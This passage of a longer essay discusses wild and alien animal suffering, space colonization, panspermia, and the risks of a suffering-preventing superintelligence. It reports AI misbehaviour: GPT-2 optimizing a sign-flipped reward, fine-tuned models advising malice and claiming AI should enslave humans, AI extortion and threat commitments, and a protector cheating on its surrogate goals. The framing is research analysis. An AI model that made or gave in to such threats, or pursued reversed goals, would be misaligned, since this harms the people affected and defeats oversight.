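Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues polled astrobiologists in early 2024 for *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*. Of those polled, 86.6 percent agreed that life probably exists elsewhere in the universe, 67.4 percent that complex life probably does, and 58.2 percent that intelligent life probably does. These figures are shares of experts, not probabilities, and "elsewhere in the universe" includes places no probe could ever reach. Vickers and colleagues think the survey justifies only moderate confidence even in simple life, because the evidence is weak.

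No reported detection of extraterrestrial life has yet convinced most astrobiologists. In *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, Vickers, Cowie and colleagues surveyed astrobiologists after two announcements in 2025. They found that 6.6 percent thought scientists had probably found life on the planet K2-18b, and 15.1 percent thought scientists had probably found signs of ancient life in a Martian rock.

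Some researchers infer that life starts easily because it started early on Earth. But intelligence took about four billion years to evolve here, and the brightening Sun will destroy the biosphere in roughly 900 million more. If evolution is usually that slow, intelligent life can arise only on planets where life started early, so any observers would find an early start on their own planet even if such starts were rare. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) allows for this and still finds odds of at least 8.7 to 1 in favor of a rapid start, if carbon isotopes correctly date the first life to 4.1 billion years ago. Someone who began with even odds would then put the probability at about 90 percent. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) also starts from even odds and reaches a probability above 91 percent by a different argument.

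Those figures are for life of any kind on Earth-like planets. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, considered every step leading to a detectable civilization. After accounting for the uncertainty in each step, they found a large probability that there is little or no alien life, even with optimistic published estimates.

There is no estimate of how likely alien life is to be able to suffer. Pearce expects early alien life to be carbon-based and to need water, as life on Earth does. If it became multicellular and developed nervous systems, he thinks evolution would probably produce pain and pleasure, because they are an efficient way to guide an animal's behavior. Tomasik replies that most alien life is probably more like bacteria or plants, and that even intelligent aliens might lack the emotions humans care about.

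Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a signal leaving Earth now at the speed of light could eventually reach anything currently within 16.5 billion light-years. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those in the observable universe. The volume within reach grows with the cube of a ship's speed, so a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only about 20 million galaxies. In about 150 billion years, our small group of galaxies will lose contact with all the others. These figures depend on the standard cosmological model, which Ord warns could be wrong.

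Rescuers would also have to arrive while there were still animals to rescue. Animals have lived on Earth for roughly 600 million years and may have at most another 900 million, or 1.5 billion years in total. More than 99.9 percent of the volume within Ord's limit is over 1.5 billion light-years away. If animal life elsewhere lasts about as long as it does here, then in nearly all reachable galaxies, rescuers would arrive after animals had died out on every world that has them today, and could help only on worlds where animals evolve later.

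Nobody has estimated the chance that trying to relieve suffering elsewhere in the cosmos would do more good than harm. Even on Earth, where Pearce wants to begin with pilot studies, nobody has tried to reprogram an entire ecosystem.

Rescuing animals on other planets would also require people to be willing to spend energy on it, and there is no estimate of how likely that is either. Tomasik expects environmentalists to want alien habitats left alone, and most other people to begrudge the energy unless they also planned to mine the planet. A lock-in could help, because people would have to support rescue only until they had made it part of the superintelligence's goals. But a minimal code, such as the one Forethought proposes for its nightwatchmen, only forbids certain acts. A duty to search the galaxy for suffering animals and redesign them is a far larger commitment, and fewer people would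 agree to make it permanent.

### Tomasik's reply

Tomasik likes the idea of rescue but thinks that a civilization capable of it would probably cause more suffering than it relieved. Rescuers can help only on planets that already have sentient life, while settlers could bring animals to planets without it, which may be far more numerous. Sending out capsules of microbes is also easier than sending machines that can find and repair an ecosystem. And people already know that animals from Earth can suffer, whereas alien suffering is a guess.

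Tomasik's strongest argument is that a biosphere uses only the sunlight that falls on its planet, while an advanced civilization could collect nearly all of a star's light and use it for computing. By Ord's figures, Earth intercepts about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts and the Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶, which is two billion times as much. Suppose rescuers end all suffering on a planet like Earth, and settlers then run computers on the star's full output. Total suffering falls only if those computers produce less than one two-billionth as much suffering per watt as the biosphere did. He therefore expects colonization to increase suffering even if every planet within reach is full of miserable animals.

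This argument assumes that computers can suffer. If Pearce is right that they can't, a star's worth of computing adds no suffering, and the main remaining concern is the spread of living animals. Pearce and Tomasik both want less suffering, and much of their disagreement is about what kinds of things can be conscious.

The argument also assumes that settlers follow the rescuers. A probe could repair a biosphere and leave the rest of the star's energy unused. Tomasik doubts that people would fund such a limited mission, but a protective superintelligence could enforce the limit, or could let settlers run only programs it knew to be free of suffering.

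In an essay last updated in 2019, Tomasik estimates a chance of about 70 percent that space colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces. He doesn't weigh happiness against suffering, and he leaves out the effects of possible compromises between people with different values. The number is his own judgment of what he would say if he had to give an estimate.

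He also mentions ways an advanced civilization might do better than he expects. For example, he gives perhaps a 10 percent chance that, after enough reflection, he would conclude that ordinary physical processes across much of the universe involve suffering. A civilization that discovered this might be able to re-engineer some of those processes.

Despite his estimate, Tomasik doesn't recommend trying to stop colonization. He thinks somebody will probably colonize space anyway, and that people who care most about suffering would achieve more by accepting colonization in exchange for safeguards. A locked-in ban on severe suffering is one safeguard they could ask for.

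### Would aliens do worse?

If humans leave a region of space empty, aliens might fill it. Tomasik works out when that possibility would justify going first. Suppose that colonization by aliens causes 1 unit of suffering. Colonization from Earth causes only 0.5 units if humane values control it, but 1 unit if they lose control to a rogue AI or to competition. Let *Q* be the probability that humane values lose control, and *P* the probability that aliens come if humans don't. The expected suffering is then

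- *Q* × 1 + (1 − *Q*) × 0.5 if humans colonize, and
- *P* × 1 if they don't.

With *Q* at one half, the first line comes to 0.75, so colonizing is better only if *P* is above 75 percent. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident, and he suspects that one half is too low for *Q*. If humane values were certain to keep control, the threshold would drop to 50 percent.

A reliable lock-in could lower *Q* by keeping humane values in control, and lower the 0.5 by forbidding severe suffering. If *h* is the suffering that colonization causes under humane control, colonization is better only when *P* is above 1 − (1 − *Q*)(1 − *h*). The table shows this threshold.

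| Chance that humane values lose control (*Q*) | *h* = 0.5 | *h* = 0.1 | *h* = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 75% | 55% | 50.5% |
| 10% | 55% | 19% | 11% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 11% | 2% |

Lowering only one of the two numbers does little to lower the threshold. A regime that kept human values in control forever but tolerated suffering simulations would leave it near 50 percent, and so would an excellent ban with a 50 percent chance of collapsing. If rescue missions removed more suffering than the settlers caused, *h* would be negative, and colonization could be better even if no aliens were coming, provided *Q* was small enough.

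Tomasik also considers the case where rogue AIs are worse than ordinary aliens and aliens are as likely as humans to build them. If a rogue AI causes 10 units of suffering and each civilization has an even chance of producing one, the threshold rises to about 95 percent. But if a lock-in removed the danger on Earth while aliens still faced it, the threshold would be only 9 percent, even with *h* at 0.5, and a lock-in matters more when a rogue AI would cause more suffering.

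How likely are the aliens? The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* simulates civilizations that expand at close to the speed of light, and finds that the answer depends mainly on how people should reason from the fact that they exist. On the self-indication assumption, a person's existence is evidence that the universe contains many observers in the same situation. It is then almost certain that humans would eventually meet other expanding civilizations. On the self-sampling assumption, people should think of themselves as random members of the observers who actually exist. One version of this gives about 85 percent confidence that there are no such civilizations in the part of the universe humans could affect. (That result could reverse if planets around small, long-lived stars turned out to be suitable for advanced life.)

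So *P* could be close to 100 percent or no more than about 15 percent. If it is close to 100 percent, colonizing comes out better even with Tomasik's original numbers, but at 15 percent it comes out better only if the lock-in is very good. For example, if *Q* and *h* were equal, both would have to be below about 8 percent.

The calculation also depends on the assumption that humans would be kinder than aliens. Tomasik thinks this is plausible, since humans are more empathetic than most animals on Earth and people generally prefer the morals they grew up with. But he points out that humans would also be more likely to create minds like their own, whose suffering humans most readily recognize. An alien civilization full of unfeeling machines might cause less suffering than a well-meaning human one.

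### Is it right to intervene?

Some people would object to helping alien animals even if rescuers could do it. On biocentric views, life has value in itself, however it feels to the creatures living it, so redesigning an alien ecosystem might destroy something valuable even if every animal in it ended up happier. Others worry mainly about human ignorance, and accuse rescuers of "playing God."

Pearce answers that doing nothing is also a choice. Anyone would pull a drowning toddler out of the water, even though the child might turn out to be Hitler's grandfather, and doctors use anesthetics despite unknown risks. He thinks that animals being eaten alive is an emergency, and that waiting for complete understanding is a poor excuse for inaction in an emergency.

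The comparison with anesthetics only partly holds, because doctors can try a drug on a few patients, watch what happens and stop. A rescue probe 50,000 light-years away would have to act on its own judgment, and Earth couldn't learn of a mistake for 50,000 years. The probe could still begin with a small area and wait, even for centuries, before doing more. Waiting would be harder to justify on Pearce's view, since animals would go on dying in agony in the meantime.

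Retiring a biosphere raises a sharper objection, because it means ending the lives or lineages of animals that seem to want to live. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* rejects some people's suspicion that anyone who considers wild animals' lives terrible must favor this. People can oppose creating new wild animals without wanting to kill the existing ones, just as they can condemn conceiving a child with the intention of abandoning it without wanting to kill orphans.

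Intelligent aliens would be different because rescuers could ask them what they wanted. Tomasik suggests that if aliens were running cruel simulations, humans might be able to persuade them to stop or offer them something in return.

### Seeding lifeless planets

Some people support directed panspermia, which means sending microbes to lifeless planets in the hope that they will evolve into a full biosphere. Tomasik (2014) describes several supporters, including Michael Mautner, who wants to maximize the total amount of living matter over time, measured in kilogram-years. Claudius Gros, who defends a seeding plan called the Genesis Project, says that life is beautiful and deserves a chance to flourish.

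Sandberg, in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, expects seeding other planets with microbes to become affordable soon, even for small countries or rich individuals, because microbes weigh almost nothing. He adds that after billions of years, the microbes' descendants could include animals that feel pain and fear, most of which would die before growing up. On a view that counts only how creatures feel, seeding might turn a dead but peaceful planet into a "suffering machine."

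*Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2022) gives two arguments against seeding other planets with life. First, suffering is common on Earth because of features of natural selection that would also be present on a seeded planet, so it would probably be common there too. Second, people who create sentient beings have duties to them, and nobody could fulfill those duties to animals that evolve long after the mission on a planet nobody will visit. The second argument doesn't depend on whether those animals would experience more suffering than enjoyment.

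Some philosophers and biologists think that wild animals' lives may contain more pleasure than suffering. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* finds their evidence weak, and adds that some agony may be too severe for any amount of pleasure elsewhere to outweigh. It also stresses that seeding life beyond Earth is nearly irreversible, whereas people who hold back can always change their minds.

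In *To seed or not to seed*, Soryl and Sandberg (2025) approach the question from different moral positions, one leaning toward biocentrism and the other toward welfare. According to Sandberg, they agree that humanity should wait for now. He adds that it can't wait too long because of cosmic time pressure, though that pressure is slight. Ord calculates that the reachable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, so waiting a million years would put only 0.02 percent of it out of reach.

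Preventing reckless seeding is a firmer reason for a protective superintelligence than rescuing alien animals, because it doesn't depend on such animals existing. The danger might be greater if people chose not to build superintelligence. Tomasik doubts that terraforming, the slow remaking of a planet to support life, will matter much, because he expects digital minds to arrive long before anyone could finish it. Without digital minds, people who wanted to spread life would have to spread biological life. But governments could inspect rocket launches without a superintelligence, and if someone noticed that a slow capsule of microbes had slipped through, a faster probe might catch it.

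## How could the protection itself lead to more suffering?

A machine built to prevent suffering could increase it in ways that an indifferent machine wouldn't. Its makers might get its goal slightly wrong, causing it to fill the universe with miserable minds. Or others might threaten to create suffering because they know the machine would give up a lot to stop them.

### Near misses

The standard example of an indifferent AI is one whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would probably kill everyone, but it would have no particular reason to create minds. An AI whose goals involved minds might create enormous numbers of them. Tomasik argues on his website Reducing Suffering that a small error in such an AI's goals could therefore cause much more suffering than the paperclip maker would. He calls this a near miss.

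In one of his examples, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. The AI's definition of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the creatures suffer from severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. In another, which he hopes is unrealistic, an AI contains a perfect description of human values, but an error reverses the sign, so the AI minimizes everything it should maximize and fills the galaxies with torment. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, adds the case of AIs that care about minds in the right way but reason badly, for instance because their method of choosing between actions is faulty.

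People make similar errors. In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked IT staff whether a security warning about Podesta's email account was real. A staff member meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate," and the attackers got in, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

Tomasik roughly calculates the risk from a sign error. If nobody specifically tried to prevent or cause suffering, the future might contain, say, a millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI with its goal reversed would create the maximum. So if the chance of a reversal were more than one in a million, building the AI would increase expected suffering, even if it would otherwise abolish all suffering.

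The same reasoning applies to milder errors. Let *d* be the suffering the future would contain without a protector, as a share of the greatest possible amount, and let *s* be the suffering a near miss would cause, on the same scale. A protector that otherwise works perfectly reduces expected suffering only if the chance of a near miss is below *d*/*s*. The table uses Tomasik's one in a million for *d*.

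| Suffering caused by the near miss, as a share of the maximum | Highest acceptable chance of it |
| --- | --- |
| All of it (reversed sign) | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Less than 1 in a million | Any |

A mild near miss matters only if it is fairly likely, while a tiny chance of a reversal could outweigh everything the protector achieves. But the figure for *d* is a guess. If competition and cruelty would otherwise produce a thousandth of all possible suffering, the protector would reduce expected suffering only if the chance of a reversal were below one in 1,000.

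This problem arises because there is far less suffering than there could be. If an error reversed the goal of an AI meant to maximize paperclips, it would cause little harm, since there would be few paperclips anyway. The same error in an AI meant to minimize suffering could create far more suffering than the AI could have prevented.

Tomasik suspects that concern for suffering does a lot of good among people who can study such questions further, but he is less sure about writing it into an AI explicitly. A protective superintelligence would need that explicit concern, and it would also have to care about unfamiliar minds. If an error reversed its goal, it would then harm those minds too. For example, if people convinced an AI that insects matter and its goal was then reversed, the future might contain astronomical numbers of tormented ants.

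A narrow goal reduces some of the risk. An AI that only prevents severe suffering has no reason to fill the universe with happy creatures, so it can't attempt that and create suffering ones by mistake. It is still as vulnerable as any other AI with a goal about suffering to a sign error, which would make it increase suffering instead of preventing it.

Tomasik draws the risk of a near miss as a curve like the Laffer curve in economics, on which tax revenue is zero at tax rates of both 0 and 100 percent. Without any research on aligning AI with human values, the risk would be about zero, because no AI would come close to those values. If the research were perfect, the risk would be zero again. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so more research increases it until the peak and reduces it afterward.

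The curve leaves out every other source of suffering. An indifferent AI might simulate people in agony because the results were useful, while a near-miss AI might avoid the worst kinds of pain. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand what makes a mind conscious and create fewer conscious minds than a well-aligned AI would. Tomasik has no firm opinion about which kind of AI would cause the most suffering overall. He thinks research aimed at avoiding near misses is a better use of effort than pushing for more or less alignment research in general.

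### The sign error of 2019

A reversal of this kind has already happened on a small scale. In 2019, OpenAI was training its language model GPT-2 to write text that people liked. People chose the best of four samples at a time, and the model received a reward based on their choices. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what people would rate worst.

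The bug reversed both the reward and the sign of a term that normally keeps the model close to ordinary language, so the output stayed fluent. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish. OpenAI had told the raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. OpenAI suggests that an emergency stop, like the cord that Toyota's workers can pull to halt production, would have let any rater end the training.

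This was a small model, and the bug did no lasting damage. But the model learned what to aim for from the raters' instructions about what to avoid. A protector with a similar bug could do the same, and its description of what to avoid would be much fuller and more accurate.

Simple precautions would catch many such errors. Tomasik mentions error-correcting memory, basic checks, and having several teams specify the goal independently. Engineers would have to finish these checks before making the goal permanent, because backups that can preserve a good goal for millions of years would also preserve a reversed one.

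Small changes in training can also have broad effects without any bug. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page) trained language models on a narrow task, writing insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and claimed that AI should enslave humans. Up to half of their answers were misaligned. This behavior is far from maximizing suffering, but it suggests that turning a well-behaved model into a badly behaved one can take less change than the model's usual behavior indicates.

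### Keeping the goal far from its opposite

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) proposes a more radical precaution, which is to keep an AI far from any design that would cause an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. A hyperexistential risk is the risk of such an outcome. An AI that maximizes *V*, a complete description of what people value, breaks this rule because one small change would make it maximize −*V*.

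Anything powerful enough to save the world is a small change away from something that would destroy it, so designers can't keep a system as far from ordinary catastrophes as from fates worse than death. Those fates are a much smaller set of outcomes, so designers may be able to keep the system many changes away from causing them.

One tempting method is to add a decoy term *W* to the AI's goal, so that it maximizes *V* + *W*. *W* assigns its lowest value to somebody writing a particular meaningless string of characters on paper. If the goal's sign flips, the AI covers the universe with paper bearing that string, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. Anyone trying to extort something from the AI would also threaten to write the string rather than to torture people.

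Yudkowsky thinks the decoy would fail. The AI would realize that anyone would write the string only because *W* is part of its goal, so it would leave *W* out when it designed its successor. The designers could instead choose an event that would sometimes happen anyway, but they would have to give the event just enough weight that the AI made a small effort to prevent it without neglecting everything else.

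Yudkowsky's deeper solution for early systems is never to tell the AI which outcomes are worse than death. The AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any side effects its operators hadn't approved. People labeling its training examples would give death and everything worse than death the same label. If an error reversed this AI's goal, it might kill everyone, but it would lack the information to aim for torture.

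The drawback is that early systems couldn't learn human values in general. Commenters on Arbital, the reference site that first carried the proposal, pointed out other problems. An AI that treated death and torture as equally bad wouldn't care which happened, and wouldn't help a patient in unbearable pain who was begging to die. It is also hard to teach an AI what people value without teaching it what they hate. For example, it can only learn that people value being free of pain by comparing that state with pain.

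A protective superintelligence is meant to find and stop the worst suffering. It can't do this without knowing what that suffering is, so the whole project could fail if it lacks that knowledge.

A list of approved program designs might partly solve this. An enforcer that only checked programs against the list wouldn't need information about why others were left off. If an error reversed its goal, it would run unapproved programs, but it couldn't pick out the ones that contained the most suffering. But whoever wrote the list would still have to understand suffering, and so would the stored judges who keep the ban's meaning intact. Denying those judges any direct power would reduce the danger but not remove it.

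Gloor's proposals are less drastic. A very good outcome requires the right people to build the first superintelligence, to choose good values, to specify them correctly and to avoid many failures that are hard to foresee. It may be much easier just to avoid the worst outcomes. Gloor therefore recommends "fail-safe" measures, which would limit suffering if people lost control of an AI:

- Researchers could compare the ways of giving an AI its values by how badly each might fail, and concentrate on the one with the least harmful failures.
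- A simpler and less ambitious backup goal could take over if the main goal failed certain safety tests.
- Early experiments could use a dummy goal that was interesting enough for research but would do little harm if the AI unexpectedly became superintelligent.

Gloor acknowledges that people with different values would have to agree on the safety tests, and that the backup goal would have to take over at the right time. The timing is a bigger problem for a protector. If its backup goal is to shut down, a false alarm leaves everyone unprotected, and anyone who wants to torture simulated people has a reason to trigger a false alarm.

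Gloor also suggests that among uncontrolled AIs, those with easily satisfied goals might cause the most suffering. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has little computing power to spare, but one whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip could use a galaxy's worth on precautions, such as simulating possible enemies in enough detail for them to suffer. A protector with a slightly wrong idea of suffering might be more like the second AI, since enforcing the ban might take only a small part of its resources.

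### When does refusing a threat work?

Even a protector with perfect goals could face threats. A threat is a commitment to do something another party regards as bad unless that party makes a concession. For example, someone with enough computing power to torture billions of simulated people might threaten to do so unless the protector hands over resources. The payoffs might be as follows.

| | Threatener | Protector |
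| --- | --- | --- |
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| The protector pays | +10 | −10 |
| The protector refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat | −1 | −100 |

Carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off by 1, so it would rather back down after a refusal. To be believed, it has to commit in advance to following through. Advanced AIs might be able to do this. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni gives the example of an AI that delegates to a subordinate with fixed instructions that others can inspect.

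If the protector gives in with probability *q*, making the threat is worth 10*q* − (1 − *q*) on average to the threatener. This is positive if *q* is more than 1/11, or about 9 percent. A protector that always gives in loses 10 each time and invites more threats, while one known to always refuse loses nothing because nobody has a reason to threaten it.

This deters only threateners who believe the protector will refuse. Once someone has made a threat, the protector loses 100 by refusing and only 10 by giving in, so the threatener may expect it to give in. The threat stops being worthwhile only if the threatener is at least 91 percent sure of a refusal. The more the protector cares about suffering, the harder it is to believe it will refuse.

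A policy of refusal can also come too late. DiGiovanni describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of something they both want. If neither can quickly check what the other has done, both may bind their successors before they discover the conflict. They could promise to back down if their demands conflict, but each might worry that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more.

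If a threat comes with probability *m* despite the policy, a protector that refuses loses 100*m* on average. A protector that gives in loses 10 per threat. If it would face only one threat, refusing is better when *m* is below 10 percent, and if it would face five, when *m* is below 50 percent. If the torture were a hundred times worse for the protector, these limits would fall to 0.1 percent and 0.5 percent.

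Someone who gives intense suffering lexical priority would want the protector to comply with a threat however small *m* was, unless complying led to more torture later. Complying might well do so, by attracting more threats or funding them. The people with the strongest objection to superintelligence would therefore find it hardest to build a protector that could credibly refuse.

### What threats could do to the value of the future

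Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss threats in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which asks whether groups with different values could reach a very good future through trade. They are fairly hopeful about trade. For instance, people with ordinary moral views might keep the Milky Way while total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, take the other galaxies, giving both groups nearly everything they want.

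Threats could undo these gains. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world would be better without her.

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't estimate how common such threats would be, but even a few could matter. Suppose a civilization spends 99 percent of its resources on happy lives and 1 percent on torture to carry out threats. If each unit spent on torture does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on happy lives does good, the total value is 99 − 100 = −1. Their two main reasons why harm could outweigh good in this way are that suffering might matter more than happiness and that it might take fewer resources to produce. If threats took a large share of resources, the future could lose most of its value even on views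 that give suffering and happiness equal weight.

The result can also be bad if a future can only be so good. On some views, adding happy lives makes little difference once there are enough of them. If good and bad count separately, and the limit on badness is at least as large as the limit on goodness, a vast civilization might reach both limits, which would make its total value zero at best.

People with good values might lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat, because they would be less willing to threaten others. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* concludes that threats could make some of these futures "worse than extinction." Moorhouse and MacAskill add that they haven't studied threats closely and that little public research exists, partly because spreading such research could make threats more likely. They favor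 trying hard to prevent threats even if doing so has some downsides, but doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would be stable. In a summary of the essay, MacAskill says that preventing threats might be quite hard.

### Surrogate goals

A protector that can't deter every threat might still be able to make threats harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* page, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to do this in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann named the idea "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post, and Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea, the decoy described above.

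*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains surrogate goals with a business dispute. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob unless he leaves the local market. Bob could make his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as it does about the advertisements. She could then threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and be just as likely to work. If the agent refused and she burned it, Bob would be unharmed.

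In the game above, the protector could adopt the goal of preventing the threatener from pointlessly destroying one unit of its own resources, and treat that destruction as equally bad as the torture. If the protector pays half the time, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| What the threatener threatens to do | Threatener | Protector, by its original values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Torture simulated people | +4.5 | −55 |
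| Destroy one unit of its own resources | +4.5 | −5 |

The threatener does as well as before, and the protector does much better. The protector could also give the threatener a reason to switch by reacting just as strongly to an act that reduces the threatener's payoff slightly less. If the destruction reduced that payoff by only 0.9 units, the threatener's expected payoff would rise to 4.55.

This is a safe Pareto improvement, which DiGiovanni defines as a change in how parties bargain that makes them all better off, whatever their original strategies were. For any *q* below 1, the protector gains 100(1 − *q*) and the threatener loses nothing, so they don't have to agree on what *q* is or what would be fair. But a policy of refusal would take away the threatener's expected gain of 4.5, so the threatener would have a reason to undermine the policy.

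A surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion. The protector still loses 5 on average, and the threatener could spend its winnings on something terrible.

### Other safe Pareto improvements

DiGiovanni also mentions simulated conflict, in which the parties agree in advance to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. (A protector would have to make sure that the simulated soldiers couldn't suffer.)

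*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies parties who can make binding agreements before they bargain. Its example is a version of Chicken, a game in which two players each choose to dare or swerve, and both get their worst result if both dare. Before playing, the players agree that each will write down "dare" or "swerve," and that the pair of words will determine what each of them does, as specified in the agreement.

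| A player's choice | Original payoff | Payoff under the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dares while the other swerves | 5 | 5 |
| Swerves while the other swerves | 3 | 4 |
| Swerves while the other dares | 1 | 3 |
| Dares while the other dares | −9 | −2 |

If both write "dare," a lottery makes them really dare 5 times out of 12 and swerve the rest of the time. If only one does, they use another move that is worth 8 to them in total instead of 6, and a payment splits this so that one gets 5 and the other 3. Each original payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to write each word as they had to make the move it names. If they choose the same way, nobody ends up worse off, whatever they would have done without the agreement.

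Agreements of this kind don't always exist. They have to replace each player's payoffs *v* with *mv* + *b*, and they can't change any outcome that is impossible to improve for one player without making it worse for the other. If a game has two different outcomes like that, *m* must be 1 and *b* must be 0, so the agreement changes nothing. The threat game has two, "no threat" and "the protector pays." A surrogate goal avoids this obstacle by changing what the protector's AI cares about. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that bets with outsiders can also make improvements possible in nearly every game where the players' interests aren't completely opposed.

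### Can an AI adopt a surrogate goal?

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat a surrogate threat like a real one. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and compared how often a model gave in to each. Simply explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked much worse than the two best methods, which did about equally well:

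- They trained a model on examples of the right responses.
- They had a model detect a threat to burn money, translate it into an ordinary threat, and respond to the translation in a new conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals.

The translation method had the fewest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues checked, for example, whether models started giving in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, or tried to stop people from burning money when nobody had made a threat.

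Even producing sensible behavior to copy was difficult. In early tests, some models never gave in to any threat, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones, so the researchers had to adjust the prompts. The trained model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old. The models could only give in or refuse, and no threatener was looking for weaknesses, as one facing a protective superintelligence would.

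### Objections to surrogate goals

A surrogate goal works only if the threatener trusts it. If the protector gives in to real threats 50 percent of the time but to surrogate threats only 40 percent of the time, a surrogate threat is worth 3.4 to the threatener instead of 4.5, and the threatener will go back to threatening torture. The protector would be tempted to cheat this way because refusing a surrogate threat does no harm by its original values. The threatener would need to read the protector's goals to rule out cheating, and nobody can yet do that for any advanced AI.

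Making conflict less harmful might also make the parties bolder, just as insurance can make people careless. The threatener might demand 15 instead of 10, for example. DiGiovanni expects parties to join a safe Pareto improvement only if joining doesn't lead the others to demand more, and considers two definitions of this condition. Under the first, each party must demand what it would have demanded if the other party hadn't joined. Under the second, each must demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other party wouldn't join. The second looks stricter, and researchers haven't settled whether it is necessary.

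The parties might also prefer different safe Pareto improvements and fail to agree on one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, proposes "renegotiation," in which each side keeps its original strategy but offers a less destructive alternative in case of conflict. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 percent share, and the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but if they can't agree, they fight for control without the device.

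The 2024 paper gives conditions under which each party would choose to take part and would do at least as well as if it had given in completely. But its results assume that the parties commit independently and can check how the others would have acted in different circumstances. They also depend on what each party believes about those who don't take part. DiGiovanni wants to find out how far researchers can relax these assumptions.

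Oesterheld has pointed out what DiGiovanni calls a "justification gap." Showing that a surrogate goal is better than the protector's default behavior doesn't show that it is better than everything else the protector could do. In the example, the surrogate goal raises the protector's expected payoff from −55 to −5, but the payoff would be 0 if the protector had a policy of refusal and everyone believed it.

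Yudkowsky's objection to decoys is weaker here, because if the AI deleted its surrogate goal, threateners would only go back to threatening torture, which the AI minds just as much.

Timing is a bigger problem for a protector whose goals are permanent. DiGiovanni warns that if developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then kills everyone, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. Surrogate goals may also work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. The protector's makers would therefore have to design its surrogate goal before they locked in the ban, while researchers still disagree about whether such goals work.

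### Would a dominant power be safe from threats?

A protector that controlled every large computer within reach would be hard to threaten, since nobody else would have the means to torture billions of minds. It would need the kind of surveillance that a ban on suffering simulations requires anyway. But concentrating power creates a risk that Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry about. If only a few people decide the protector's goals, they are less likely to hold the best moral views, and there may be nobody with better views for them to trade with.

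The protector would also have to survive the period before it became dominant, when its makers would have announced how much they cared about preventing suffering and rivals would still have their own data centers. Even after it took control, someone who seized one data center for an hour could run enough fast minds to use as hostages. An enforcer that could retake the building within minutes would limit the damage but might not prevent it.

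Threats could become a problem again over long distances. A settlement 100 light-years away could disable its local enforcer and threaten to torture its inhabitants, and no help from Earth could arrive in time. An alien AI could make the same kind of threat. Gloor thinks AIs expanding from different civilizations might fight when they meet, though they might also compromise.

Threats over such distances would be slow and hard to verify. A demand from that settlement and Earth's reply would take 200 years, and Earth might have no way of checking that the victims existed or that the settlement would spare them if Earth gave in. This gives the protector a good reason to refuse. But the settlement would also find it hard to check whether the protector would refuse, or whether its surrogate goal was genuine. Every enforcer would need to have its policy on threats from the start, because a threatener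 100 light-years away could commit itself long before it heard what Earth had decided.

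## Who would set the terms, and by what right?

For a superintelligence to enforce a ban on suffering, someone has to decide which minds it protects, how bad suffering must be before the ban applies, how much risk of suffering to accept, and what to do about threats. Greater intelligence may not settle these questions. If the ban is permanent, those decisions bind everyone who lives afterward.

A ban on torture doesn't need the consent of would-be torturers, but it would also burden people who never meant any harm. They would have to accept inspections of their computers, and some would not be allowed to create happy minds because no inspector could be sure those minds wouldn't suffer. Whoever sets the terms therefore needs a right to impose these burdens on innocent people, as well as some claim to speak for the victims.

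### Five candidates

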